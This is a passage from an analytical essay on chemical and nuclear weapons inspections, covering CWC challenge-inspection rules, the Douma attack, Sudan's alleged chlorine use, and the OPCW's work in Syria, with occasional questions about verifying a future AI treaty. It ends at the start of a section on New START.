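### Rules against attacking inspected sites

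Israel had bombed an inspected site before, in June 1981, when it destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. Iraq went on admitting the agency to its declared sites and built a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. A bombed state may therefore keep admitting inspectors while moving the work it wants to protect out of their sight.

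The IAEA's General Conference later declared that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Grossi cited this declaration on the first day of the 2025 bombing, but it had no effect on the fighting. The wording is weak because an attacker can claim that the site's purpose was not peaceful, which is the question inspectors are there to help answer.

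India and Pakistan have a stricter arrangement. In a 1988 agreement, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, whatever their purpose. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. Listing a site protects it, so each government has a reason to declare its sites. Each can also answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and that threat probably does more than the agreement to make the promise credible.

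An AI agreement would also require states to tell their rivals where their most valuable data centres are. Should it ban the parties from attacking any data centre open to inspection, and what would make a government believe that promise?

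## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and that state must permit it (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). No other global treaty in force gives its members as strong a right to inspection. The IAEA, for example, can press Iran to open an undeclared site, but its inspectors can't enter without Iran's agreement.

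The Convention took effect in April 1997. As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have used its right to request a challenge inspection, although several have accused others of making or using chemical weapons.

### The retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In April 1984 the American vice president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have opened military and other government-owned sites to inspectors at very short notice, with no right of refusal. People called the idea "anywhere, anytime". The Soviet Union rejected the draft, as some of the draft's American supporters had probably expected. Soviet officials complained that it would cover nearly all of their state-owned industry but not private American factories.

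In August 1987 the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. American officials became less enthusiastic about the idea once they had to consider foreign inspectors entering their own secret sites. Britain had been running trial inspections at its own military sites to find out how much a host could conceal without defeating the purpose of the inspection. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a weaker version, which gave the host time to negotiate and let it limit what inspectors saw. The Convention, finished in 1992, follows the same approach.

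*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a student note by Greengarden in an American law journal, still cites the principle of "anytime, anywhere inspections with no right of refusal", although the proposal behind that phrase was not adopted in full. The host has no legal right to refuse an inspection, but it can take about five days to open the site and can cover some of what is inside.

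### From request to access

The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. It must specify the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport), the size and type of the site, and its own observer. It must also explain its suspicion and supply "all appropriate information" behind it. The timetable is from the Convention's Verification Annex, as given in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Hours in the table are counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry unless otherwise noted.

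| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Hour 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where the team starts monitoring the exits itself |
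| Hour 108 | The host has let the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection itself, which can last longer only if the host agrees |

The Council's voting rule favours the requesting state. At the IAEA, a majority of the Board has to support a demand for access, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection proceeds if at least nine of them abstain or support it. The Council may have to decide before it knows the exact location, because the requesting state can withhold it until shortly before the host receives its 12-hour notice.

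The perimeter is the line around the site that the team will inspect. If the host objects to the requested line, it can propose another, and the two sides negotiate. The Annex requires the alternative to include the whole of the requested perimeter, so a host can only widen the line. This rules out the much narrower perimeter that Greengarden expects a host like Syria to propose. Widening the line keeps inspectors further from the suspect building while they wait and gives them more ground to search afterwards. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the host's line, that line becomes final. The 108-hour limit is made up of 36 hours to reach the site and these 72 hours of negotiation.

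The convention lets a host keep inspectors out for up to five days, including the 12 hours' notice. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran up to 24 days.

Five days is still long enough to empty a storeroom, so the Annex provides for monitoring at the exits. The inspectors can log, photograph and film the traffic, ask to look inside departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. Exit monitoring still leaves gaps, although Greengarden thinks it would prevent a host from moving weapons undetected. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and need not record anything until 12 hours after, so trucks can leave unrecorded for a full day. The host may then keep the records itself for up to another day. Even after the inspectors take over, they may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

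No inspector may be a citizen of either the requesting or the inspected state. A similar rule might have prevented some of UNSCOM's trouble in Iraq by keeping Americans off any team the United States requested. The requesting state's observer, however, can be one of its own citizens, may speak to its embassy throughout the inspection, and hears the team's findings as they come in. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

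The actual timetable would also depend on logistics. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a May 2002 exercise in Washington in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. In the scenario, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors to a large chemical complex. Two airlines each flew there once a day with ten free seats, and no charter plane was available for a week. The organisation had no budget for challenge inspections, so it would have had to cut routine ones to pay for the trip. By the time of the exercise, eight countries had held practice inspections, but only with teams of about ten.

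### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate access to each place. The Annex calls this managed access. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and to measures that protect national security. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computer systems and switch off instruments that show data;
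- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the Convention's lists, or what those chemicals break down into;
- let inspectors choose only a set number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms and contents of a sensitive building;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not cover or close anything to hide a violation.

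British officials concluded from their trials that no building is so sensitive that a host cannot offer some form of access. They also found that when hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected they were being led around. Because the government was testing itself and had no breach of the treaty to hide, the trials are stronger evidence that managed access can protect secrets than that it can detect a violation.

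Inspectors are more likely to find a violation in a challenge inspection if they already know where to look. If one of 20 buildings contains chemical weapons and the inspectors choose five at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the right one. With a reliable tip, they can go straight to it.

The limit on sample analysis is a particular problem for detecting chlorine weapons. The Convention lists sarin, which has no significant use except as a weapon, but not chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water. Using chlorine as a weapon is just as illegal. If the host restricted the analysis to listed chemicals, samples from a shed full of chlorine cylinders could come back clean, and inspectors would have to find the bombs or the equipment for filling them.

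### Why nobody has asked

By the time of Tucker's workshop, five years after the Convention came into force, people were already worried that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose its credibility. That January John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, had called challenge inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool". The United States had been accusing Iran of breaking the Convention for years, and in 2000 alleged that Iran held several thousand tons of chemical agents, but it never asked for an inspection.

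A government deciding whether to request an inspection must consider what happens if the inspectors find nothing. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. Suppose a government is 80% sure a rival is cheating, and an inspection would expose a real cheat half the time. In 100 such cases, the inspectors would miss 40 of the 80 cheats and would also find nothing in the 20 innocent states. After a clean result, the chance that the rival is cheating would still be 40 in 60, or 67%, but the rival would present the result as proof of its innocence. The Executive Council must also consider whether the request was an abuse and, if so, whether the requesting state should help pay for the inspection.

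This fear grows once a government has announced its conclusion. An inspection might confirm what the government has already said, or embarrass it, as the search for weapons in Iraq embarrassed the United States. American law also lets the US government impose sanctions based on its own findings, so it does not need the OPCW's.

The requirement to supply information may discourage governments that rely on secret sources from requesting an inspection. Tucker suggested this as a reason for the American silence over Iran. This is plausible when the case rests on one informant or an intercepted phone call. But the Annex asks for "appropriate" information, which leaves the requesting state some choice, and Greengarden notes that thousands of videos from Syria had made much of the evidence there public.

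Governments may also expect retaliation for requesting an inspection. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the Convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a request together, so that no single state is the obvious target, and expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. But he also argues, correctly, that eleven sympathetic members can stop the Council from blocking an American request. Eleven members could do the same for a Syrian request. A state with secret military sites should therefore assume that a retaliatory inspection would go ahead, and rely on managed access to limit what inspectors learn.

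Even if Russia and China supported a suspect state, they would have no veto in the Executive Council and would need 29 other votes to stop an inspection. They could still argue about procedure. China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a state must first exhaust all forms of consultation. The European Union replied that the negotiators deliberately softened the text, from saying that members "shall make every effort" to consult first to saying that they "should, whenever possible". The EU's reading is better, because the same paragraph of the Convention begins by preserving the right to a challenge inspection. The suspect's allies would have more influence after the inspection, because the Executive Council needs 28 votes to act on a violation and Russia or China could veto any measures in the Security Council.

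Governments also have easier ways to raise a suspicion, none of which require an inspector to enter the country. Under Article IX, a member can ask the Council to obtain clarification from another state. The Council must forward the question within 24 hours, and the state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the member can ask again, and the Council may have experts examine the available information. After 60 days without a resolution, the member can ask for a special session of all the Convention's members.

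In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) judges that informal questions, technical assistance missions and deadlines from the Council worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria. Trapp helped negotiate the Convention and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years, so he knows the system well but is not a detached critic of it. The milder procedures have remained popular since the attacks. For example, the UK and 12 other states used the clarification procedure over reports that Russian forces had used banned chemicals in Ukraine (UK government, 2024). The United States had already concluded that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent on the Convention's lists.

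The main reason challenge inspections have gone unused is probably that states have simpler ways to resolve suspicions. Many suspicions arise from late paperwork or honest mistakes, which do not warrant sending 30 inspectors at 12 hours' notice. This does not explain why the United States accused Iran without requesting an inspection, since questions had evidently failed to settle the matter. Fear that inspectors would find nothing is a better explanation in that case, perhaps together with concern for secret sources. No government has fully explained in public why it held back.

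The first request for a challenge inspection would also attract enormous attention and set a precedent for later ones. Governments therefore have a reason to wait for a perfect case, and that reason gets stronger with each year that nobody makes a request.

### Should someone have asked after Douma?

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The gas killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian government sites, firing 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre outside Damascus.

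Greengarden argues that the states that struck Barzah should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They knew enough about the site to aim missiles at it, so they could have supplied the coordinates for a perimeter. He counted twelve Council members that had condemned Syria and supported the strikes, one more than the eleven needed to keep the Council from blocking a request. There was also enough time for an inspection. If the Director-General had notified Syria on 8 April and the team had landed 12 hours later, Syria would have had to give it access by 13 April, the day before the strikes.

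The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice and reported no violations of the Convention. Both visits gave Syria far more warning than the five days a challenge inspection would have allowed. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW announced that the first would begin ten days later, but Syria postponed it on security grounds. The team entered on 25 February, more than five weeks after the announcement, and did not see every area.

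There were good arguments against a request too. Laura Holgate, a former American official, warned that if OPCW inspectors went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use it to discredit the organisation. She was talking about investigations of attacks, but her point applies even more to a site that inspectors had already cleared twice. Syria might also have refused, and Greengarden admits that this could have damaged the whole system. The Security Council had demanded in 2013 that Syria give inspectors unrestricted access to any site, so another legal right to access would not have changed much if Syria meant to obstruct them.

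A request before the strikes would still have been worth making. A clean result at Barzah would have embarrassed the three governments, but destroying a building that inspectors had twice cleared was nearly as awkward. The final report of a challenge inspection goes to every member and must describe how much access the host gave, so Syria could not have presented a refusal as a scheduling problem. The inspection probably would not have found chlorine, though. Syria would have had a day to drive the cylinders away, and could have claimed that any left behind were for making medicines. Investigations of the attacks themselves followed a different procedure.

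### Sudan, 2025–2026

Sudan joined the Convention in 1999. Its army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024 (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). The United States first made the accusation publicly in May, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan continues engagement with Washington over chemical weapons claims*. Sudan denied the accusation, and the army's chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, said that a national committee would investigate and report immediately.

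The French broadcaster France 24 later reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 13 September. The Rapid Support Forces held the refinery at the time.

By March 2026 the committee had still published nothing. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* told Sudan to release its findings "without further delay". The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) asked Sudan to declare its chemical munitions and any factories that made them, so that the OPCW could verify their destruction. It also warned that the United States would "revisit" its approach to Sudan's seat on the Council if Sudan did not settle the matter quickly.

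The committee's interim report appeared in July 2026, fourteen months after Burhan had promised an immediate one. It found no evidence of chemical weapons "in the locations examined". That may be true, but Sudan chose the locations. The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, replied that a domestic committee was no substitute for independent verification and asked for "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW. The United States added new sanctions later that month. Sudan said it had invited American experts to investigate on site and that Washington had not answered. Article IX allows two states to arrange an inspection between themselves, but Sudan would have controlled the terms, and the OPCW would have had no part in it.

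More evidence emerged in September, when the Washington Post described documents and videos that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites for making and testing them. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the material, so someone wanted it published, but more than two dozen inspectors, intelligence officials and other experts found it credible. Former OPCW officials also interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), they found consistent signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, including about 20 refinery workers with breathing problems, but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a weapon.

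The OPCW told The National that several states had already formally asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026). The organisation said it was ready to give more support "should it be formally requested". Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, said that only the member states could mandate an investigation.

Sudan repeated at the Council's October session that it opposed any use of chemical weapons and would keep cooperating with the OPCW, according to *苏丹重申恪守《禁止化学武器公约》* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. On 23 November the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference of members that the organisation was concerned and had offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports of a stockpile. She also asked any state with relevant information to share it, according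 to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

Sudan told the same conference that its national committee had begun to verify the allegations. Its state news agency's account, published on allAfrica as *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), does not mention Sudan accepting the OPCW's offer. The day after Dallafior spoke, the conference approved a list of African members for the next Council that left Sudan out. This looks like the result Washington had threatened, but Rwanda lost its seat too, so ordinary rotation may explain part of it. Sudan stays on the Council until May 2027.

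None of these steps gave inspectors access. The clarification requests had been submitted by 10 September, so the 60-day limit had passed by 9 November at the latest. Any state that had asked for clarification could then have sought a special session of all the members if its concern remained unresolved. Any member, whether or not it had asked, could also have requested a challenge inspection. Sudan would have had no vote on the matter and would have needed 31 other members to block the inspection, which is hard to imagine.

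Most of the explanations for why states have not used challenge inspections apply only weakly to Sudan. Much of the evidence is already in the newspapers, and Sudan could do little to deter the United States by threatening an inspection in return. But the United States could still reasonably fear that inspectors would find nothing. Sudan has known since 5 September which sites the press connected with the weapons, so a short-notice inspection in December would not surprise it. The inspectors would also have to travel through a civil war. An inspection of the refinery would follow the Convention's separate rules for alleged use and would take place two years after any chlorine had dispersed. The clinic's medical records, if they survive, might be better evidence than the soil.

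The United States may also prefer a deal. Sources told The National that Washington might press Sudan to investigate itself, admit to the programme and destroy the weapons, which would give the White House a public success. This would be cheaper and safer than an inspection if Sudan told the truth. But Sudan would again write its own declaration, and the OPCW would still need access to check that it was complete.

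### Does an unused right have any value?

A government that keeps chemical weapons in a secret store knows that any other member could demand an inspection within days. That risk may deter some governments from building such a store. Outsiders would not notice if it did, so the lack of requests cannot show whether the right to demand inspections deters anyone. Syria went on using chlorine as a weapon after it joined the Convention in 2013 and became subject to challenge inspections.

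The right to request a challenge inspection might also encourage governments to accept milder visits. A state that expects a challenge inspection has good reason to invite a technical assistance mission first, since it would be friendlier and attract less publicity. Trapp mentions technical assistance missions that OPCW staff offered, or carried out with member states that had offered to help. It is hard to know whether the states that accepted this help were worried about a challenge inspection, since a cooperative state would have accepted it anyway.

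Sudan's response to accusations against it suggests that the threat of a challenge inspection has become too weak to have this effect. In more than a year, it has set up its own committee and invited American experts, but has not publicly accepted the OPCW's help. If it had thought a challenge inspection likely, it should have found the OPCW's November offer attractive. A single member state could probably have made the threat believable by asking the Director-General whether a team was ready to leave, as the Annex allows, and letting Sudan learn of the request.

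Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection, but the member that does so bears the diplomatic consequences. The organisation's staff cannot make the request instead. In an AI agreement with only a few parties, a request would nearly always come from a rival. Should any party, the inspectorate, or both be able to request an inspection of a suspect data centre?

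## Syria and the chemical weapons inspectors, 2013 to 2026

Syria has apparently never faced a challenge inspection, but it has dealt with other chemical weapons inspectors since 2013. President Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors remove the weapons it had declared, but obstructed them when they looked for undeclared weapons or tried to find out who had used chemical weapons. Since 2025, a new government has opened sites and archives, so inspectors can now check some of the conclusions they had reached from outside the country.

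### Ghouta and the accession of 2013

In March 2013 Syria asked the UN to investigate a suspected chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. The UN also wanted to examine attacks that other governments blamed on Syria, and the two sides argued for five months about where the inspectors could go. Sellström, the former UNSCOM inspector, brought a team to Damascus on 18 August.

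Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs a short drive from the team's hotel. The inspectors needed the government's permission to cross the front line. Syria gave it on 25 August, after shelling the area for days. The team went in the next day and came under sniper fire. American officials said the permission came too late to be credible. But sarin leaves breakdown products in soil and in victims' blood, and the inspectors found enough of them to report "clear and convincing evidence" of its use. Their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets.

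Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avert threatened US air strikes, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). Like Iraq in 1991, it consented to inspection to avoid being bombed.

The threat got Syria to give up the chemical weapons it was willing to admit to having. Other countries removed and destroyed 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons and precursors (the ingredients for making them), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Agency Chief Says Damascus Meetings First Step Towards Improved Ties*. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, during its civil war. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

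### Gaps in the declaration

The OPCW sent a separate team to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. Between 2014 and 2026 the team raised 26 issues and resolved seven of them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

For seven years, the OPCW team assessing Syria's declaration met regularly with Syrian officials in Damascus. In 2021, Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert while offering to admit the other members. The OPCW would not let Syria choose who assessed its declaration, so the OPCW postponed the next round of talks. In January 2023, the OPCW partly gave way and sent a smaller team to do limited work. Syria had delayed the main talks for nearly two years by refusing one visa, and could say throughout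 that it was willing to meet.

### A veto and a new team

A second group of OPCW inspectors, the Fact-Finding Mission, investigated reported attacks. It could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The Security Council therefore set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW in 2015 to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible" (United Nations, 2016). In its first year, the inquiry examined nine cases and blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard agent.

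In October 2017 the inquiry found Syria responsible for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Part of the evidence came from the stockpile Syria had surrendered. Each way of making sarin leaves its own impurities, and those in the Khan Shaykhun samples matched the precursor that inspectors had taken out of Syria in 2014. The access Syria gave in 2014 thus helped the inquiry identify it as the attacker three years later, when it was no longer cooperating.

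Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the inquiry that autumn, the first of them two days before the Khan Shaykhun report appeared. It complained that the investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples when they visited the airbase the aircraft had allegedly used. These were real gaps, though the inquiry had a good reason to stay away from the town, which jihadist rebels held. Ending the mandate did not lead to a more thorough investigation.

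The inquiry closed in November 2017. In June 2018, the Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify perpetrators itself, a decision Russia could not veto. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, but Assad's government never let it into Syria.

### Two weeks to reach Douma

After the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, Syria asked the OPCW to investigate, and Russia promised to help. An advance team set out on 12 April and the rest followed the next day, according to a leaked draft report published by Bellingcat (2020), a group that investigates conflicts from public sources. The inspectors then waited in Damascus and took their first samples in Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

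Syrian and Russian officials blamed the delay on security. They had some grounds, since someone shot at UN security staff who scouted the site on 18 April. Western governments suspected that Syria and Russia were using the time to clean up the site. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* reports that the mission saw evidence of tampering, and the leaked draft describes incomplete access to key apartments.

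Chlorine gas disperses within hours, but it reacts with wood, paint and concrete, so the inspectors could still test samples for the compounds it leaves behind. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission concluded that the attacker had probably used chlorine. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) points out that the inspectors had collected these samples themselves, which they had been unable to do in many earlier cases. They therefore had a full chain of custody, a record of who held each sample from collection until the laboratory opened it. If local rescue workers collect a sample and carry it over the border, that record has a gap at the start, and the accused government can say that someone added the chemical on the way.

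### How investigators named the perpetrator from outside

The Identification Team began investigating the Douma case in January 2021. It asked Syria for access several times, and in December 2021 offered to meet Syrian officials wherever and whenever they liked. More than a year later it had received no answer. Syria had been storing the two gas cylinders found in the buildings, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them.

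In its report on the attack, the OPCW (2023) lists what the team used instead:

- Samples. The team had results for 70 samples, including those that the Fact-Finding Mission had taken in Douma, and commissioned new studies from a third laboratory and a forensic institute.
- Witnesses. It assessed statements from 66 people. It did not approach anyone whom contact with investigators would have endangered, and heard reliable accounts of threats against medical staff and rescuers.
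- Munition remnants. Three munitions specialists, one of them working separately from the other two, studied the cylinders from the evidence that colleagues had recorded before Syria reported their loss.
- Physical tests and simulations. Two institutions dropped real cylinders, and experts simulated almost 80,000 paths that a cylinder could have taken.
- Weather data and gas models. Weather records came from separate sources, and two independently built models showed how the gas would have spread.
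- Images. Specialists checked where and when people had filmed their videos, and the team compared them with satellite pictures.

The team reconstructed the attack from this evidence. One cylinder hit the top of a three-storey building, burst and released chlorine into the floors below, killing the 43 victims, all of whom the team could name. The other broke through a nearby roof but only leaked, mildly affecting the first people to arrive. The team concluded that both had fallen from the air. Only the government's side had aircraft, and the team traced the cylinders to at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter from the Dumayr airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit.

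The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard. It requires less than the "clear and convincing" evidence of sarin in Ghouta, and much less than a criminal court would need to convict a pilot. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not rule that Syria had broken the Convention, and it left that decision to the member states.

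I think the evidence for Douma comfortably meets this standard. The different kinds of evidence could not all have gone wrong for the same reason, since a witness's bias does not affect how a steel cylinder dents when it falls. But Douma is a favourable case for investigating from outside, because the team's colleagues had been inside the buildings three years earlier. Without their samples and measurements, the team would have had to rely much more on material others had collected.

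### How Syria and Russia attacked the findings

Russia argued that the member states had acted "ultra vires", beyond their legal powers, when they created the team, so nobody had a duty to cooperate with it. When the team asked Russia in January 2022 for any evidence about Douma, Russia repeated this argument and sent none. The objection had some basis, because the Convention does not expressly give the OPCW the task of naming perpetrators. But the Convention also requires the Conference to review compliance, which is hard to do without asking who used a weapon. Shortly before the team was created, Russia had also used its veto to close a body that it might have preferred.

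Both governments maintained that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western support. The team considered whether these groups had filmed people pretending to be ill, brought in bodies from elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand under existing holes, or spread household bleach to imitate chlorine. The team says it pursued each possibility and could not obtain any concrete information to support them.

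The staging theory gained some support from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 a website published an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector, who thought the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW opened an inquiry into the leak, described in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Finding out who leaked the assessment could not settle whether it was right, and Russia exploited that. The drop trials and simulations published in 2023 were a better response because they tested the inspector's claim directly.

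Syria and Russia had a stronger argument about earlier cases, in which investigators had worked from abroad with samples that others had collected. This was a weakness, though Syria was in a poor position to complain about it while it kept out the team responsible for identifying perpetrators. The war was also part of the reason investigators worked from abroad. After attackers ambushed a fact-finding team near the town of Kafr Zeita in May 2014, the mission did much of its work outside the country. In Douma, where the inspectors had full custody of their samples, Syria and Russia rejected the findings just as firmly. Better custody in the earlier cases evidently would not have persuaded them either, but in Douma it made their objections less convincing to everyone else.

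### How long the findings took

The perpetrator team had issued five reports by January 2026.

| Attack | Report | Time between them | Perpetrator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force |
| Douma, April 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian air force |
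| Marea, September 2015 | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian air force |

Most of the longest delays came before the team opened the case. The team did not exist until 2019, and it then took a few cases at a time. Its investigations lasted two years for Douma and 21 months for Kafr Zeita, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Access might have shortened the investigations, but probably not to weeks. The Fact-Finding Mission got into Douma and still took almost eleven months after the attack to publish its final report, which did not name a perpetrator.

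### Syria loses its vote

In response to the first of these reports, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and settle all open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this, so in 2021 the member states suspended its vote and its right to stand for the Council, and barred it from holding office in the organisation.

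During the suspension, Syria remained a member with all its duties, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026), by the head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, stresses that the suspension did not affect Syria's duty to admit inspectors. But Assad's government did not change course to get its vote back, and it was refusing the declaration expert a visa in the same year it was suspended.

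### What a new government opened

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. His delegation included a member of the OPCW team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks, the first from that team to enter Syria. Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025, and the organisation has kept staff in Damascus since October 2025, except for a period in spring 2026 when threats in the region forced them to leave.

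The visits confirmed that Assad's declaration had been false. It had named 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others had some connection with chemical weapons. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 sealed boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in June Syria amended its declaration.

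Inspectors still faced obstacles after Syria began cooperating. In January 2026 they learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the UN said repeated Israeli attacks had impeded the search for weapons and endangered the teams, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The same report describes the first destruction of chemical munitions in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. A team confirmed in August that Syria had irreversibly destroyed 42 aerial bombs, and the UN's disarmament chief informed the Security Council of this on 3 September. The bombs were in a category that covers unfilled munitions, so destroying them was a much smaller job than the 2014 removal.

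The OPCW has also asked Syria for military logs, daily reports and flight records that may bear on attacks still under investigation. Similar records for Douma would be the best available test of the findings the team made from outside Syria. If they showed a helicopter leaving Dumayr at the right time, they would confirm the team's method as well as its conclusion. So far the new evidence mainly supports what inspectors had long believed about Syria's declaration and does not yet independently check who carried out each attack.

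Syria got its vote back on 9 July 2026, before it had met the conditions set in 2020 and with 19 of the 26 issues still open. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), a decision by the member states, had allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made" and stated that it set no precedent. Sixty-seven states sponsored the restoration, and the Council adopted it by consensus.

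This was a sensible compromise. Proving that a declaration is complete can take years even with full cooperation, and the original condition would have kept punishing a government for its predecessor's lies. The OPCW gave up some influence over the remaining 19 issues, but suspending Syria's vote had not given it much influence before. The new government had stronger reasons to cooperate, including better relations with the West. The United States had announced the day before that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

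### The budget gap

By November 2026 the inspectors had access to Syria but were running out of money to work there. Member states owed the OPCW about €20 million in dues, or 24% of its €83 million budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes most of the gap to the United States, the organisation's largest contributor, and reports that the destruction of munitions in Syria might have to stop. Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 23 November that she had ordered every branch to pause operations from 1 December to review the situation, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026).

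The shortage had been building for weeks. In October, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that Washington had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. According to Abdulghany, the OPCW expects to need an extra €12.3 million for Syria in 2027, which is less than it is missing in dues. A long pause would also be risky. The 75 cylinders vanished while inspectors were working in the country, and nobody can promise that the remaining sites will stay intact without inspectors there.

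The OPCW took almost five years to identify Syria's air force as the perpetrator of the Douma attack, and it gathered or analysed most of its evidence outside the country. A state that refused AI inspectors could finish a forbidden training run within a month and use the model for years before a similar investigation reached a finding. How much evidence should the parties to an AI agreement require before they respond, if a full investigation would take too long?

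## Russia, the United States and the end of New START inspections

Russia and the United States inspected each other, whereas the inspectors in Syria worked for an international organisation. For most of three decades, each country let the other's officers examine its nuclear missiles because its own officers could do the same in return. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to resume the visits.

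### Living outside a missile factory

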